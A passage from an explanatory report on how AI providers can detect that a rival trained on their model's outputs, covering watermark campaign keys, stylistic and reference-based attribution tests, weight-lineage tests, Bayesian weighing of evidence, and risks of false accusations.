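That probably explains much of the teacher's loss of accuracy. At this strength, the teacher got 67% of GSM8K problems right, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. In the most realistic test, with black-box access to a student unlike the proxy, the method detected 55 of 100 marked students and flagged none of 100 unmarked ones. An ordinary green list that reduced the teacher's accuracy by a similar amount detected 24.

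### Marks for a single account or campaign

Xu and colleagues expect a provider to use their mark only on requests that look like extraction, so that other customers get normal answers. This could also link Brock's model to the 600 accounts, whereas a global watermark can link it only to Alder's text.

Suppose that as soon as Alder suspects those accounts, it switches them all to one key that no other customer has. If Brock's model later shows that key's preferences, this is good evidence that Brock trained on answers Alder sent to those accounts, and it is unlikely that Brock got the text from another customer. Using one key for the whole campaign also avoids splitting the signal among hundreds of accounts.

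The closest published test used datasets instead of accounts. Zhang and colleagues watermarked a medical dataset and a maths dataset with different keys, then fine-tuned one model on both. The p-values were about 10⁻¹²⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁴ with the right keys, and close to 1 with the wrong ones. Two campaigns that both collected maths answers would probably be harder to separate, because their keys would often favour different words in the same contexts. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) similarly proposes giving each authorised user a slightly different version of a condensed training dataset, so that a model trained on a leaked copy can be traced to the user who leaked it.

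A campaign key still wouldn't show which of the reseller's customers had collected the answers. Alder could narrow this down by giving each prompt template its own key, if only one customer used that template. Alder would also have to let the campaign continue for a while, because its earlier answers would carry the general key. Xu and colleagues found that their signal weakened as the marked share of the training data fell.

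Claude's watermark does not work this way and contains nothing that identifies a user. Anthropic cited no campaign-specific mark in its February accusations. A provider that used campaign keys would have good reason to keep them secret, since distillers who knew about them could weaken the signal by mixing answers from unconnected accounts.

### The cost to customers under suspicion

Three US security agencies have recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Many customers could be affected. In the earlier example of a fairly good classifier, about 92% of the flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers.

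How much this matters depends on the alteration. Switching an account from one distortion-free key to another should not noticeably affect the customer, so Alder could reasonably do it on fairly weak suspicion. Xu and colleagues' mark is much harder to justify at the strength they tested, because a customer who relied on the model for calculations would get wrong results more often. Ma and colleagues formally require that their watermark leave the teacher almost as accurate as before, which seems the least a paying customer should expect.

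If the damage is less visible, distillers have more trouble filtering out the bad answers, but innocent customers also lose the warning that a garbled answer would have given. If Alder is confident enough to give a customer worse answers, it could instead suspend the account or ask for identification, and the customer could then object. Either step would also alert a real distiller, which is presumably why the agencies suggest giving worse answers secretly.

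## Comparing two models' behaviour when no mark was planted

Watermarks and planted fingerprints help only if the owner added them before the distiller collected the answers, which Anthropic had not done in the Alibaba case. Without them, the owner has to check whether the suspect model shares habits the teacher already had. This is harder to turn into proof, because other models may share those habits, and without a secret key nobody can calculate what score to expect from a model that was not distilled from the teacher.

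### Models that give another model's name

The easiest sign for the public to notice is a chatbot that names another company as its maker. Suppose a user asks Brock's model who made it, and it answers "Alder". Brock's training data probably included text from or about Alder's model, but Brock could have collected that text by accident, since the web contains many copied chatbot conversations.

The name may also come from the system prompt. *Stemma* shows that the software for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models adds a prompt beginning "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" if the user supplies none. An operator can change that line in seconds, and a distiller can delete the teacher's name from its training data with a search-and-replace. A model that gives the right name may therefore still be a student.

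It is also possible that the other model wrote the answer. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded requests from Kimi's customers to Claude, so a reply in Kimi that claimed to come from Claude could have been accurate. A tester has to rule out forwarding before using the comparisons below, because otherwise the tester may be comparing the teacher with itself.

### Shared phrases and similar answers

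Some models have stock phrases that a student could copy. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, counted a few of them in 200 maths answers from each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, about seven times each. None of these is so unusual that it could only have come from one teacher, and a distiller can suppress them by asking the teacher for a different format.

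Comparing whole answers doesn't work much better. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students, each on one of three teachers, and tried to pick the right teacher from four candidates. They counted how many word sequences each student's answers shared with each candidate's. This method picked the right teacher for every student of Llama-3.3-70B, a third of the students of Qwen3-8B and none of the students of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

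### Classifiers that recognise a model's style

A trained classifier can detect much subtler habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) collected many models' answers to the same prompts and fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers, to recognise which model wrote each answer. The resulting classifier was highly accurate, and remained so when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer. Much of a model's style must therefore lie in its choice of words rather than their order.

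This type of classifier is much less accurate on text unlike the text it was trained on. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested it on text from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). It named the right family 99.56% of the time when the subjects and model versions were familiar, but only 65.27% when both were new. A student differs from its teacher by more than a version number, so the 99.56% figure is little evidence of how well a classifier would identify the teacher from the student's text.

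Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, reached 74.27% on the harder test. It adapts a separate copy of a Qwen model to each family's writing, then attributes a new text to the family whose copy predicts it best. The researchers also tried it on six public models with documented teachers, using only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates. For each model, it attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts to the right family. It attributed two students of GPT models to GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

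They then applied it to models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. It attributed to Claude 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% of those by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% of those by Zhipu's GLM 5.2. It attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT. Anthropic has accused all four developers of distilling Claude, so the first three results fit its accusations. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

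Ko and colleagues do not assume that any of these models was distilled, and they are right to be careful. They also found that Grok-4.7 and four South Korean models most resembled GPT. Either text from GPT models has reached nearly every developer, or GPT's style is close to how recent models write by default. Either way, resembling GPT is weak evidence that any one of these models was distilled from it.

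ATLAS can also reject a text when none of the three candidates explains it better than the unadapted Qwen model. It rejected 68.2% of the texts by Falcon3-7B-Instruct and 74.6% of those by Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, neither of which has a reported teacher from the three families, but at most 0.4% of the texts by any of the seven recent Chinese models. This is some evidence that the Chinese models learned from the three families, but Falcon3 and Granite are small models from 2024. A recent large model that had never trained on text from those families would be a fairer comparison, but it may be impossible to find one.

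### Tracing a teacher through grammar

In 2025, Wadhwa and colleagues built a classifier to trace a model's teacher from the order of parts of speech in the model's output, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb. Because the classifier ignores the words themselves, it depends less on the subject of the text.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that classifier on 12 public models. Other groups had made all 12 by further training two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. Given ten candidate teachers, the classifier named R1 for 9 of the 12 models when the prompts were maths problems, but for only 1 when they were ordinary conversation.

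Jang and colleagues proposed a better way to use the same information, called SCOUT. It counts runs of three to five parts of speech in each candidate's answers and measures how far the suspect's answers are from that profile. It then corrects for the fact that some candidates are close to everyone. If d is the suspect's average distance from a candidate, μ is the average distance of the other candidates from that candidate and σ is how widely their distances vary, the score is

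Z = (d − μ) / σ,

and the candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher.

Suppose Brock's model is at a distance of 0.30 from Alder's and 0.28 from Cedar's. Other models are on average 0.40 from Alder's and 0.30 from Cedar's, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.05 in both cases. Brock's model therefore scores −2 against Alder's and −0.4 against Cedar's. It is unusually close to Alder's but only about as close to Cedar's as most models are, even though its distance from Cedar's is smaller.

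SCOUT identified R1 as the source for all 12 models, with both maths and conversation prompts. Ten of the 12 had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training that used no more of R1's text, so traces of R1 were still detectable after that training. The method needs only text from the suspect model, so it is one of the few that Alder could use on a rival's closed model.

The method can name only a teacher that the tester included among the candidates, and it became much less accurate when those candidates included close relatives of the real teacher. Jang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on other text could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify. The test was also narrow, covering twelve descendants of one teacher, R1, whose long reasoning may be easier to recognise than most models' writing.

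### Measuring a change from an earlier model

A comparison is more informative if the tester can see what changed during the training in question. Rawat and colleagues' main method therefore compares the suspect with a reference model, usually the base model it was built from or an earlier version, and finds which candidate teacher's text has become more familiar to the suspect.

The tester sends public prompts to each candidate teacher and collects the answers. For each answer, made of tokens t₁ to t_L, the tester calculates

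f = (1/L) × Σ [log p_S(tᵢ) − log p_R(tᵢ)],

where p_S and p_R are the probabilities that the suspect and the reference model give to each token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The score is the average that training on a teacher's text pushes up, minus the same average for the reference model.

The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose Cedar's answers have an average log-probability of −0.6 under Brock's model and −0.7 under its reference, while Alder's answers average −0.9 and −1.4. Cedar's answers are more predictable under both models, but the scores are 0.1 for Cedar and 0.5 for Alder, so the training raised the likelihood of Alder's answers much more. When teachers were ranked by raw likelihood, without the reference model, the right teacher came first for only 2 of the 19 students.

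One candidate will always come first, even if the suspect never learned from any of them. To decide whether to accuse the winner, Rawat and colleagues use the margin δ, the winner's average score minus the runner-up's. They choose a threshold τ that best separates known cases, then test whether the margin is reliably above it. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between the top two candidates across N prompts,

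t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N).

The tester switches to a rank-based test when the differences don't follow a normal distribution. Because the tester picks the winning candidate after seeing the scores, they multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates. They call a model distilled only if the corrected p-value is below 0.05 on two separate sets of prompts and the winning teacher is the same on both.

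For example, if δ is 0.10, τ is 0.067, s is 0.2 and N is 200, t is about 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.01. The corrected value is 0.03 with four candidates, so the result counts, but it rises to 0.09 with ten candidates, so the result no longer counts.

These p-values account only for chance variation in the tester's choice of prompts, not for differences between innocent models or a threshold that is wrong for this suspect. A p-value of 10⁻²⁶ therefore doesn't mean that only one innocent model in 10²⁶ would be flagged.

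The method needs the suspect's probability for every token of text that the tester supplies, although Rawat and colleagues describe it as needing only black-box access. It needs only text from the candidate teachers. Alder would therefore normally need Brock's weights, along with a suitable reference model.

### How well the reference-based test worked

Rawat and colleagues built their students from four small base models, three teachers and two sets of maths prompts. They kept the 19 students that distillation had improved. Each had trained on about 1,000 answers, and the tests used different prompts from the training.

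The method ranked the right teacher first for all 19 student models. In a separate experiment, it did so for a student trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers, and it also worked when the researchers used programming prompts to test students trained on maths. It did worse when the teacher had written its answers under highly customised instructions that the tester didn't know, and picked the right teacher for two of four students. It got three right when the tester showed the candidate teachers examples of the student's answers.

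It also ranked the right teacher first out of ten candidates for all seven public models in the main real-world test. DeepSeek had distilled six of them from R1, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers.

But when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, the method didn't identify R1 for any of the seven. This is a serious problem for outsiders, because the leading closed models hide their full reasoning. Alder has its own model's reasoning and could check its logs to see whether Brock received full traces, summaries or only answers. It could then test Brock's model with text in the same form. Final answers can be enough if they are what the student trained on. Llama-3.3-70B produces no separate reasoning, and the method still ranked it first for all seven of its students.

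Ranking the right teacher first is easier than deciding whether any candidate was the teacher. To test the method on the second task, Rawat and colleagues removed the real teacher from the list and checked whether the method identified one of the others as the teacher. They ran this test twice, first with a threshold fitted to other students of the same teachers, then with one fitted only to students of different teachers.

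| Real teacher | Students | Ranked first | Detected | False detections, teacher seen in calibration | False detections, teacher not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The 5 false detections in 19 matter more in a real case, because an accuser will rarely know which teachers to calibrate for. The threshold didn't carry over because teachers leave signals of very different strength, so one low enough to detect Llama's students was too low for the others. Even zero false detections in 19 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. All these students had been distilled from some model, so the experiment measures how often the method identifies the wrong teacher, but not how often it would flag a developer that hadn't distilled anyone's model.

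The method detected six of the seven public models. It missed s1.1-32B because R1 came first by too small a margin on one set of prompts. When the researchers removed R1, the method made no false detections.

Jang and colleagues repeated the test on a similar set of 19 students and found more errors, with 3 false detections for familiar teachers and 10 for unfamiliar ones. SCOUT made no false detections in either case and detected 18 of the 19 students. Rawat and colleagues' method was right for all 12 descendants of R1 with maths prompts, but for none of them with one set of conversation prompts and only four with another. Alder would therefore need to use its logs to work out which subject to test, as it would with a watermark.

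The method can also miss distillation if the reference model is poorly chosen. When Jang and colleagues used the already distilled model as the reference instead of its original base, the method identified R1 for only 3 of the 12, even with maths prompts. The reference already had R1's traits, so the subtraction removed them. If Brock had been distilling Alder's model for years, comparing Brock's latest release with its previous one could hide the distillation.

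### The unusual characters of o1 and o3

OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models use an unusually large number of characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues based a separate test on this. They prepared two versions of each of a set of o1 answers, one with the original characters and one with each non-ASCII character replaced by a code, so that a bullet point became \u2022. They measured how much less familiar the coded version was than the original to the suspect model, then subtracted the same difference for a reference model.

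Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's answers and reasoning summaries, and these had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Eight of the nine models they used as innocent comparisons had gaps below 0.01, but Google's Gemma-3-12b-it had a gap of 0.037. All three Gemma 3 models among the nine had statistically significant gaps, so an accuser relying only on p-values would have accused Google of distilling o1 in all three cases. Rawat and colleagues say the size of the gap matters more, and they treat it as a cue rather than standalone evidence. A distiller could also remove the signal by replacing the characters before training.

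DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.937, about 13 times the largest among the students. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it appears, because the gap depends heavily on the reference model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.32 with a smaller GPT-OSS model as the reference and 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. R1's reference was also a much older and smaller model, whereas each student's reference was the same model just before distillation. R1's large gap could therefore partly reflect years of other changes in how developers train models.

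### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their methods to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They describe this work as preliminary and unable to support definite conclusions, because the developers may have used several teachers, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

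The clearest case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has a natural reference in QwQ-32B-Preview. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. The dates also fit, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between Alibaba's releases of the preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. The researchers say this raises the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs. R1's licence allows distillation, so such training would have been authorised.

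o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took this, together with the character test, as a sign that R1 might have learned from either model. However, their reference was an early DeepSeek base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. When they used that kind of reference for Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, their method picked the wrong teacher every time. The R1 result is consistent with OpenAI's accusation but adds little evidence for it.

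GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, shows how misleading a ranking can be. It has no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL instead. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, and o1 ranked low. Rather than read this literally, as evidence that OpenAI distilled its Chinese competitors, the researchers suggest that all these models may share a connection to o1, which scores poorly as a candidate because OpenAI hides its reasoning. They call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

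### Tests of shared weights

A second kind of test, the lineage test, checks whether one model's weights come from another's, for example because a developer downloaded a model and fine-tuned it. Distillation passes on behaviour but not weights. If Brock trained a Qwen model on Alder's answers, a lineage test could correctly link the resulting model to Qwen, but that link would not be evidence for or against distillation from Alder.

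*Stemma* is a lineage test that Alder could run through Brock's API. The source model's owner selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source keeps giving the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, but unrelated models rarely give that answer. The owner then asks the suspect each question with the options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's wrong answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence of common descent than shared right answers, because two models that know the same facts will agree on right answers anyway.

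The owner needs the source model's token scores to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspect. In tests on 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. In its benchmark, a distilled model counts as a relative of the base model it was built on, not of its teacher. For instance, a Mistral model distilled from a DeepSeek one belongs to the Mistral group. The results therefore don't show whether the method would link a student to its teacher.

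A tester with access to both models' weights can compare them more directly. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' attention changes when one word in a sentence changes. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. The test uses 60 pairs of prompts, such as one in which parallel lines never intersect and one in which they always do. It records how each model's attention shifts within each pair, then scores the two models' similarity from 0 to 1. It is designed to detect whether a suspect derives from a particular model's weights.

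Models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B scored above 0.98 against the original. In the paper's larger test of 36 related and 33 unrelated models, some unrelated models scored above the paper's stated limit of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.25, the method found all 36 related models but also flagged 8 unrelated ones, giving a precision of 82%. With a threshold of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but found only 28 of the related ones.

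An intermediate score can be hard to interpret. FuseLLM, a version of Llama 2 trained on the output probabilities of two other models, scored about 0.79 against each of them, although it had not inherited their weights. Treating any high score as proof of copied weights could therefore lead to a false accusation of theft.

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can detect whether a model derives from a particular training run. Models tend to memorise recent training data better than older data, so a finished model retains a faint trace of the order of its training examples. The owner checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples from later in the owner's training run. If the owner shuffled the data at random, the probabilities from a model independent of that run would correlate with the order only by chance, whatever data it trained on. The owner can therefore calculate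 an exact p-value without testing unrelated models for comparison.

In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test also showed that the developers of one Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one named in its documentation. To run the test, the owner needs a record of the training order and either the suspect model's token probabilities or enough of its text predictions to estimate them.

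A student is not strictly independent of its teacher's training run, because it learns from answers that depend on that run. Those answers could in principle carry some of the trace to the student, but it would presumably be much fainter than in the models Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, which had inherited weights.

A lineage test can help with a distillation case by showing which open model a rival started from. If *Stemma* linked Brock's model to Qwen, Alder could download that Qwen model and use it as the reference in Rawat and colleagues' test, as long as it could get token probabilities from Brock's model. A match with Alder's closed model would be far more serious, because Brock could have inherited Alder's weights only if someone had stolen or leaked them.

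## False accusations, innocent explanations and the combined weight of evidence

A positive test on Brock's model would not prove that Brock distilled Alder's. An honest developer's model can acquire another model's traits in several ways, and even a good test sometimes flags a model that has acquired none. Alder needs to work out how likely these explanations are before it accuses anyone, and everyone else has to consider whether Alder rigged the test.

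### How an honest model can come to resemble a teacher

The most obvious source is the web, since developers train on archived web pages, many of which chatbots now write. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the July 2026 sample, it found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages give a date, so these are not a random sample of new pages, but *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found the same figure for newly published websites. Across all pages in the July sample, the share was about 10%, according to The Next Web (2026).

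A model trained on web pages that contain chatbot output may name the wrong maker or use a chatbot's favourite phrases. A watermark test is much less likely to flag it, because one provider's watermarked text would make up only a small part of a crawl, and the gradient test in *Watermark Basins* missed small shares of watermarked text.

Developers also download collections of model answers published by others, like the set of Alder's answers that someone posted in April. One real model that Rawat and colleagues examined, X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, learned programming from synthetic data from several reasoning models, with prompts written by OpenAI's o3-mini. If one of those reasoning models had been Alder's, a watermark test could correctly find Alder's mark in a model whose developer had never sent Alder a query.

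The link can be longer than that. Brock might train on the outputs of another developer's open model, which had itself been trained on Alder's outputs. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used AI agents to trace such links through the technical reports, code and dataset descriptions behind four model releases. They found 1,060 documented dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. In one case, they traced the fine-tuning data for a model called DR Tulu back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet through an intermediate source called ScholarQA.

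Not all of those 1,060 dependencies will have passed on another model's style, because the count includes models that only filtered data, read scanned documents or graded answers. But the count leaves out undocumented dependencies. Adhikesaven and colleagues say that even the original developers didn't know about several of the dependencies, so a developer that denies having used Claude's outputs could be sincere but wrong.

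A chain like this can also cause a test to identify the wrong teacher. If Alder's model writes an answer and Cedar's model rewrites it before Brock trains on it, Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify Alder, Cedar or neither.

Contractors are another possible source. AI developers pay people to write example answers, and some will paste the question into a chatbot. If contractors took a quarter of a 10,000-answer dataset from Alder's model, Brock would have 2,500 of its answers, more than the 1,900 traces each student in *Watermark Basins* learned from. Brock might have forbidden chatbot use in its contracts and paid extra for human work.

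Two developers can produce similar models without either using the other's text. If both reward step-by-step solutions and numbered headings, both models will write them. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may also answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge. Its method therefore looks for an answer that the owner's model is unlikely to give to a normal prompt but likely to give after a particular change to the prompt.

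The table shows which kinds of test each explanation could fool, including a watermark with a campaign key, used only for suspected accounts.

| Innocent explanation | Comparison of behaviour | General watermark | Campaign key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text in a web crawl | Yes | Only if enough of it carries the mark | Very unlikely |
| Public dataset of Alder's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the answers came from the campaign |
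| Intermediate teacher | Yes | Perhaps, if the mark survives a second round of training | Perhaps, if that teacher's developer ran the campaign |
| Contractors who used Alder's model | Yes | Yes, if enough of them did | Only if they used the campaign's accounts |
| Common training methods | Yes | Only by chance | Only by chance |

### From a positive test to a probability

The chance that a suspect model is innocent depends on what share of models were distilled to begin with, so a p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean that chance is only one in a thousand.

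Suppose 1% of models have learned from Alder's marked text, and Alder tests one that it has no other reason to suspect. The prior, which is the probability before the test, is then 1%. With a three-token window, the gradient test in *Watermark Basins* caught 45% of students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 100 that had learned from the text and about 10 of the 9,900 that hadn't. A flagged model would therefore still have about an 18% chance of not having learned from the text.

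The same calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. For a positive test, it equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 45% / 0.1% = 450. If the prior probability that the accusation is true is 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 450 gives odds of 450 to 99, or about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%.

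At a looser threshold, the same test caught 65% of students with a false-positive rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio is then only 65, and the probability that a flagged model is a student is about 40%, so most flagged models would be innocent.

Alder should also report how strong the result was, not just which threshold the model passed. Among students, 20% pass the 1% threshold but fail the 0.1% one, as do 0.9% of innocent models. That result has a likelihood ratio of about 22, and the probability that a model with it is a student is only 18%.

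The prior makes a large difference, as does a negative result:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result, likelihood ratio 450 | After a positive result, likelihood ratio 65 | After a negative result at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 98% | 88% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 98% | 36% |

A negative result does little to clear a serious suspect, because the test misses more than half of the student models. If Alder estimated from its logs that there was a 50% chance Brock had distilled its model, a negative result would lower that only to 36%.

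No choice of prior is neutral. Alder will want a high one, and Brock will want a low one, saying that nobody had reason to suspect it of distillation. An expert can avoid taking sides by reporting the likelihood ratio and showing the probability of distillation that results from several different priors.

The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, because the 45% true-positive rate comes from small students that learned one subject from one teacher. Further training on ordinary data can hide the mark. If it hid the mark in half of all distilled models, the true-positive rate would be about 22.5%, and the probability would fall from 82% to 69%. The false-positive rate matters even more. It averages 0.1% across keys but is much higher for some. If the rate for Alder's key were 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 90 and the probability to 48%.

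Calibration also requires a varied set of innocent models. In a study of watermarked mixture-of-experts models, te Lintelo and colleagues first set a threshold that should have flagged 1% of the unmarked OLMoE model's own text. It flagged 4.7% of human text, 4.1% of text from another model family and 4.5% of text from a harmless fine-tune of the same model. If a test catches 80% of marked texts, raising its false-positive rate from 1% to 4.7% would cut the likelihood ratio from 80 to 17. The researchers then calibrated on all four kinds of text and used the strictest threshold, which kept the average false-positive rate for the three harder kinds between 0.4% and 1.3% on new texts.

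### Marked text from an innocent source

All these probabilities concern one claim, that the suspect learned from text marked with Alder's key. A watermark hit doesn't show who collected that text. If honest developers trained a model on marked text they had found elsewhere, the test is supposed to flag that model, so the hit doesn't count towards the false-positive rate.

Suppose 2% of honest developers trained on a public dataset containing enough of Alder's answers for the test to work as well as it does on a deliberate distiller's model. The test would flag 45% of their models and 0.1% of the other honest developers' models. The overall rate among honest developers is then

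0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 1.0%.

The likelihood ratio for the claim that Brock obtained the answers from Alder without permission is therefore about 45 instead of 450. With a prior of 1%, the probability of that claim is 31%, although the probability that Brock's model learned from marked text is still at least 82%. An accuser who quotes the higher figure to support the more serious claim misleads people, even if the test worked perfectly.

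Alder would do better to search public datasets for its answers and check when they appeared than to use a more sensitive test, which would also flag more of the honest developers' models. If nobody had published enough of those answers to matter before Brock trained its model, the 2% would be much too high. If Brock names a dataset, Alder can test whether it carries the mark and whether it is large enough to explain the result.

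### Testing many models at once

An owner without a particular suspect may test every rival on the market. Suppose Alder tests 100 innocent models, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate. If the results are independent, the chance of falsely flagging at least one model is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If Alder runs five such tests on each model, one per subject, the chance rises to over 99%.

The stricter 0.1% threshold reduces the chance for 100 tests to about 10%. To lower it to 1%, Alder could divide 1% by the number of tests and use a threshold of 0.01% for each. The gradient test would then need at least 9,999 decoy keys.

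In practice the results wouldn't be fully independent, because Alder would use the same key each time. Some keys might flag several innocent models while most flagged none. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average would still be one false accusation per 100 tests, but several could occur together and look like an industry-wide campaign.

Alder should therefore say how many models and subjects it tested, including any negative results. If it publishes only its one positive result, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 1% when it was 63%. Alder can fairly use a screening test to decide whose account records to examine, as long as it then looks for evidence of a different kind. Repeating the test on new prompts guards against an unlucky choice of prompts but not against an unlucky key.

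### Combining logs with model tests

Evidence from Alder's logs and evidence from Brock's model can be much stronger together than either is alone. If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence here means that, whether we assume Brock is guilty or innocent, finding one piece does not change the probability of finding the other.

Suppose Alder finds the name of an internal Brock project in a few prompts from the 600 accounts. Alder estimates a 40% chance of finding such a name if Brock had trained on Alder's answers. It estimates a 2% chance if Brock hadn't, because Brock's engineers might have used the same reseller for ordinary programming. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises a prior of 1% to about 17%.

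Alder then tests Brock's model for the watermark and gets a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 450. Brock's project names have no effect on whether an innocent model happens to match a secret key, so it is reasonable to multiply:

(1/99) × 20 × 450 ≈ 91.

Odds of 91 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99%. For the more serious claim that Brock obtained the answers without permission, the watermark's ratio was only 45. If the log evidence again has a ratio of 20, the probability is 90%.

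The 2% is the weak point because Alder guessed it, whereas the rates for the watermark test came from an experiment. If the true figure were 10%, the likelihood ratio for the log evidence would be only 4, and the 99% would fall to 95%. Alder could check its guess by searching for the project names of companies it has no reason to suspect.

Alder can use its logs to decide which subject to test without raising the risk of a false accusation, because an innocent model is no more likely to match the key on maths than on programming. Using the logs this way also improves Alder's chances of catching Brock if it is guilty.

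Likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied when the pieces of evidence share a cause. Suppose Alder runs a second watermark test on the same answers from Brock, with a likelihood ratio of 100 when used alone. Multiplying 450 by 100 gives 45,000, which would raise a prior of 1% to a probability of 99.8%. But both tests look for the same key in the same text, so whatever caused a false result in one may well cause a false result in the other.

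The value of the second result depends on how much it adds once Alder knows the first. Suppose that, among models flagged by the first test, the second flags 60% of the distilled ones and 50% of the innocent ones. Its likelihood ratio is then only 60/50 = 1.2, so the combined ratio is 540 and the probability rises from 82% to just 85%.

Comparisons of behaviour are especially prone to counting related evidence as independent. If Brock's model calls itself Alder, uses Alder's phrases and looks like Alder's to a style classifier, all three similarities could come from one batch of chatbot conversations in a web crawl. Similarly, the method used by Rawat and colleagues produced false detections even though it required two sets of prompts to agree. That requirement offered little protection because both sets relied on the same badly calibrated threshold.

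### Accusers who cheat

Everything so far assumes that Alder is honest. But Alder competes with Brock, and an accusation could scare off Brock's customers even if it later proved unfounded.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest accuser can manufacture evidence. The paper studies image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, rather than language models. In most of the schemes it attacks, an owner registers a secret set of pictures with wrong labels that only its own model, or a copy, should give. If a suspect model gives enough of the same wrong labels, the ownership claim succeeds.

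A dishonest accuser can instead alter the pictures slightly so that almost any classifier will get them wrong. These are called transferable adversarial examples, because a picture designed to fool one model often fools others. Liu and colleagues trained between two and ten models of their own, adjusted the pictures until those models got them wrong, and then tested the pictures on models that had copied nothing.

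The false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested when the threshold was midway between the scores of innocent and copied models. Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, was among the falsely accused models. It gave the accuser's chosen label for 68% of the pictures, above the highest of these thresholds for a scheme that counted matching labels, which was 55.5%. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, excluding the time to train the helper models.

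The attack requires no access to the suspect model, so the accuser can register the pictures before that model exists. An early registration date therefore doesn't prove that the evidence is genuine.

Work on language models describes similar risks. *FIT-Print* (2025) warns that a developer could register a transferable fingerprint and use it to claim models that others trained independently. *iSeal* (2025) points out that when an owner extracts a fingerprint from a finished model instead of planting one, anyone with API access can extract similar features and claim the model as their own.

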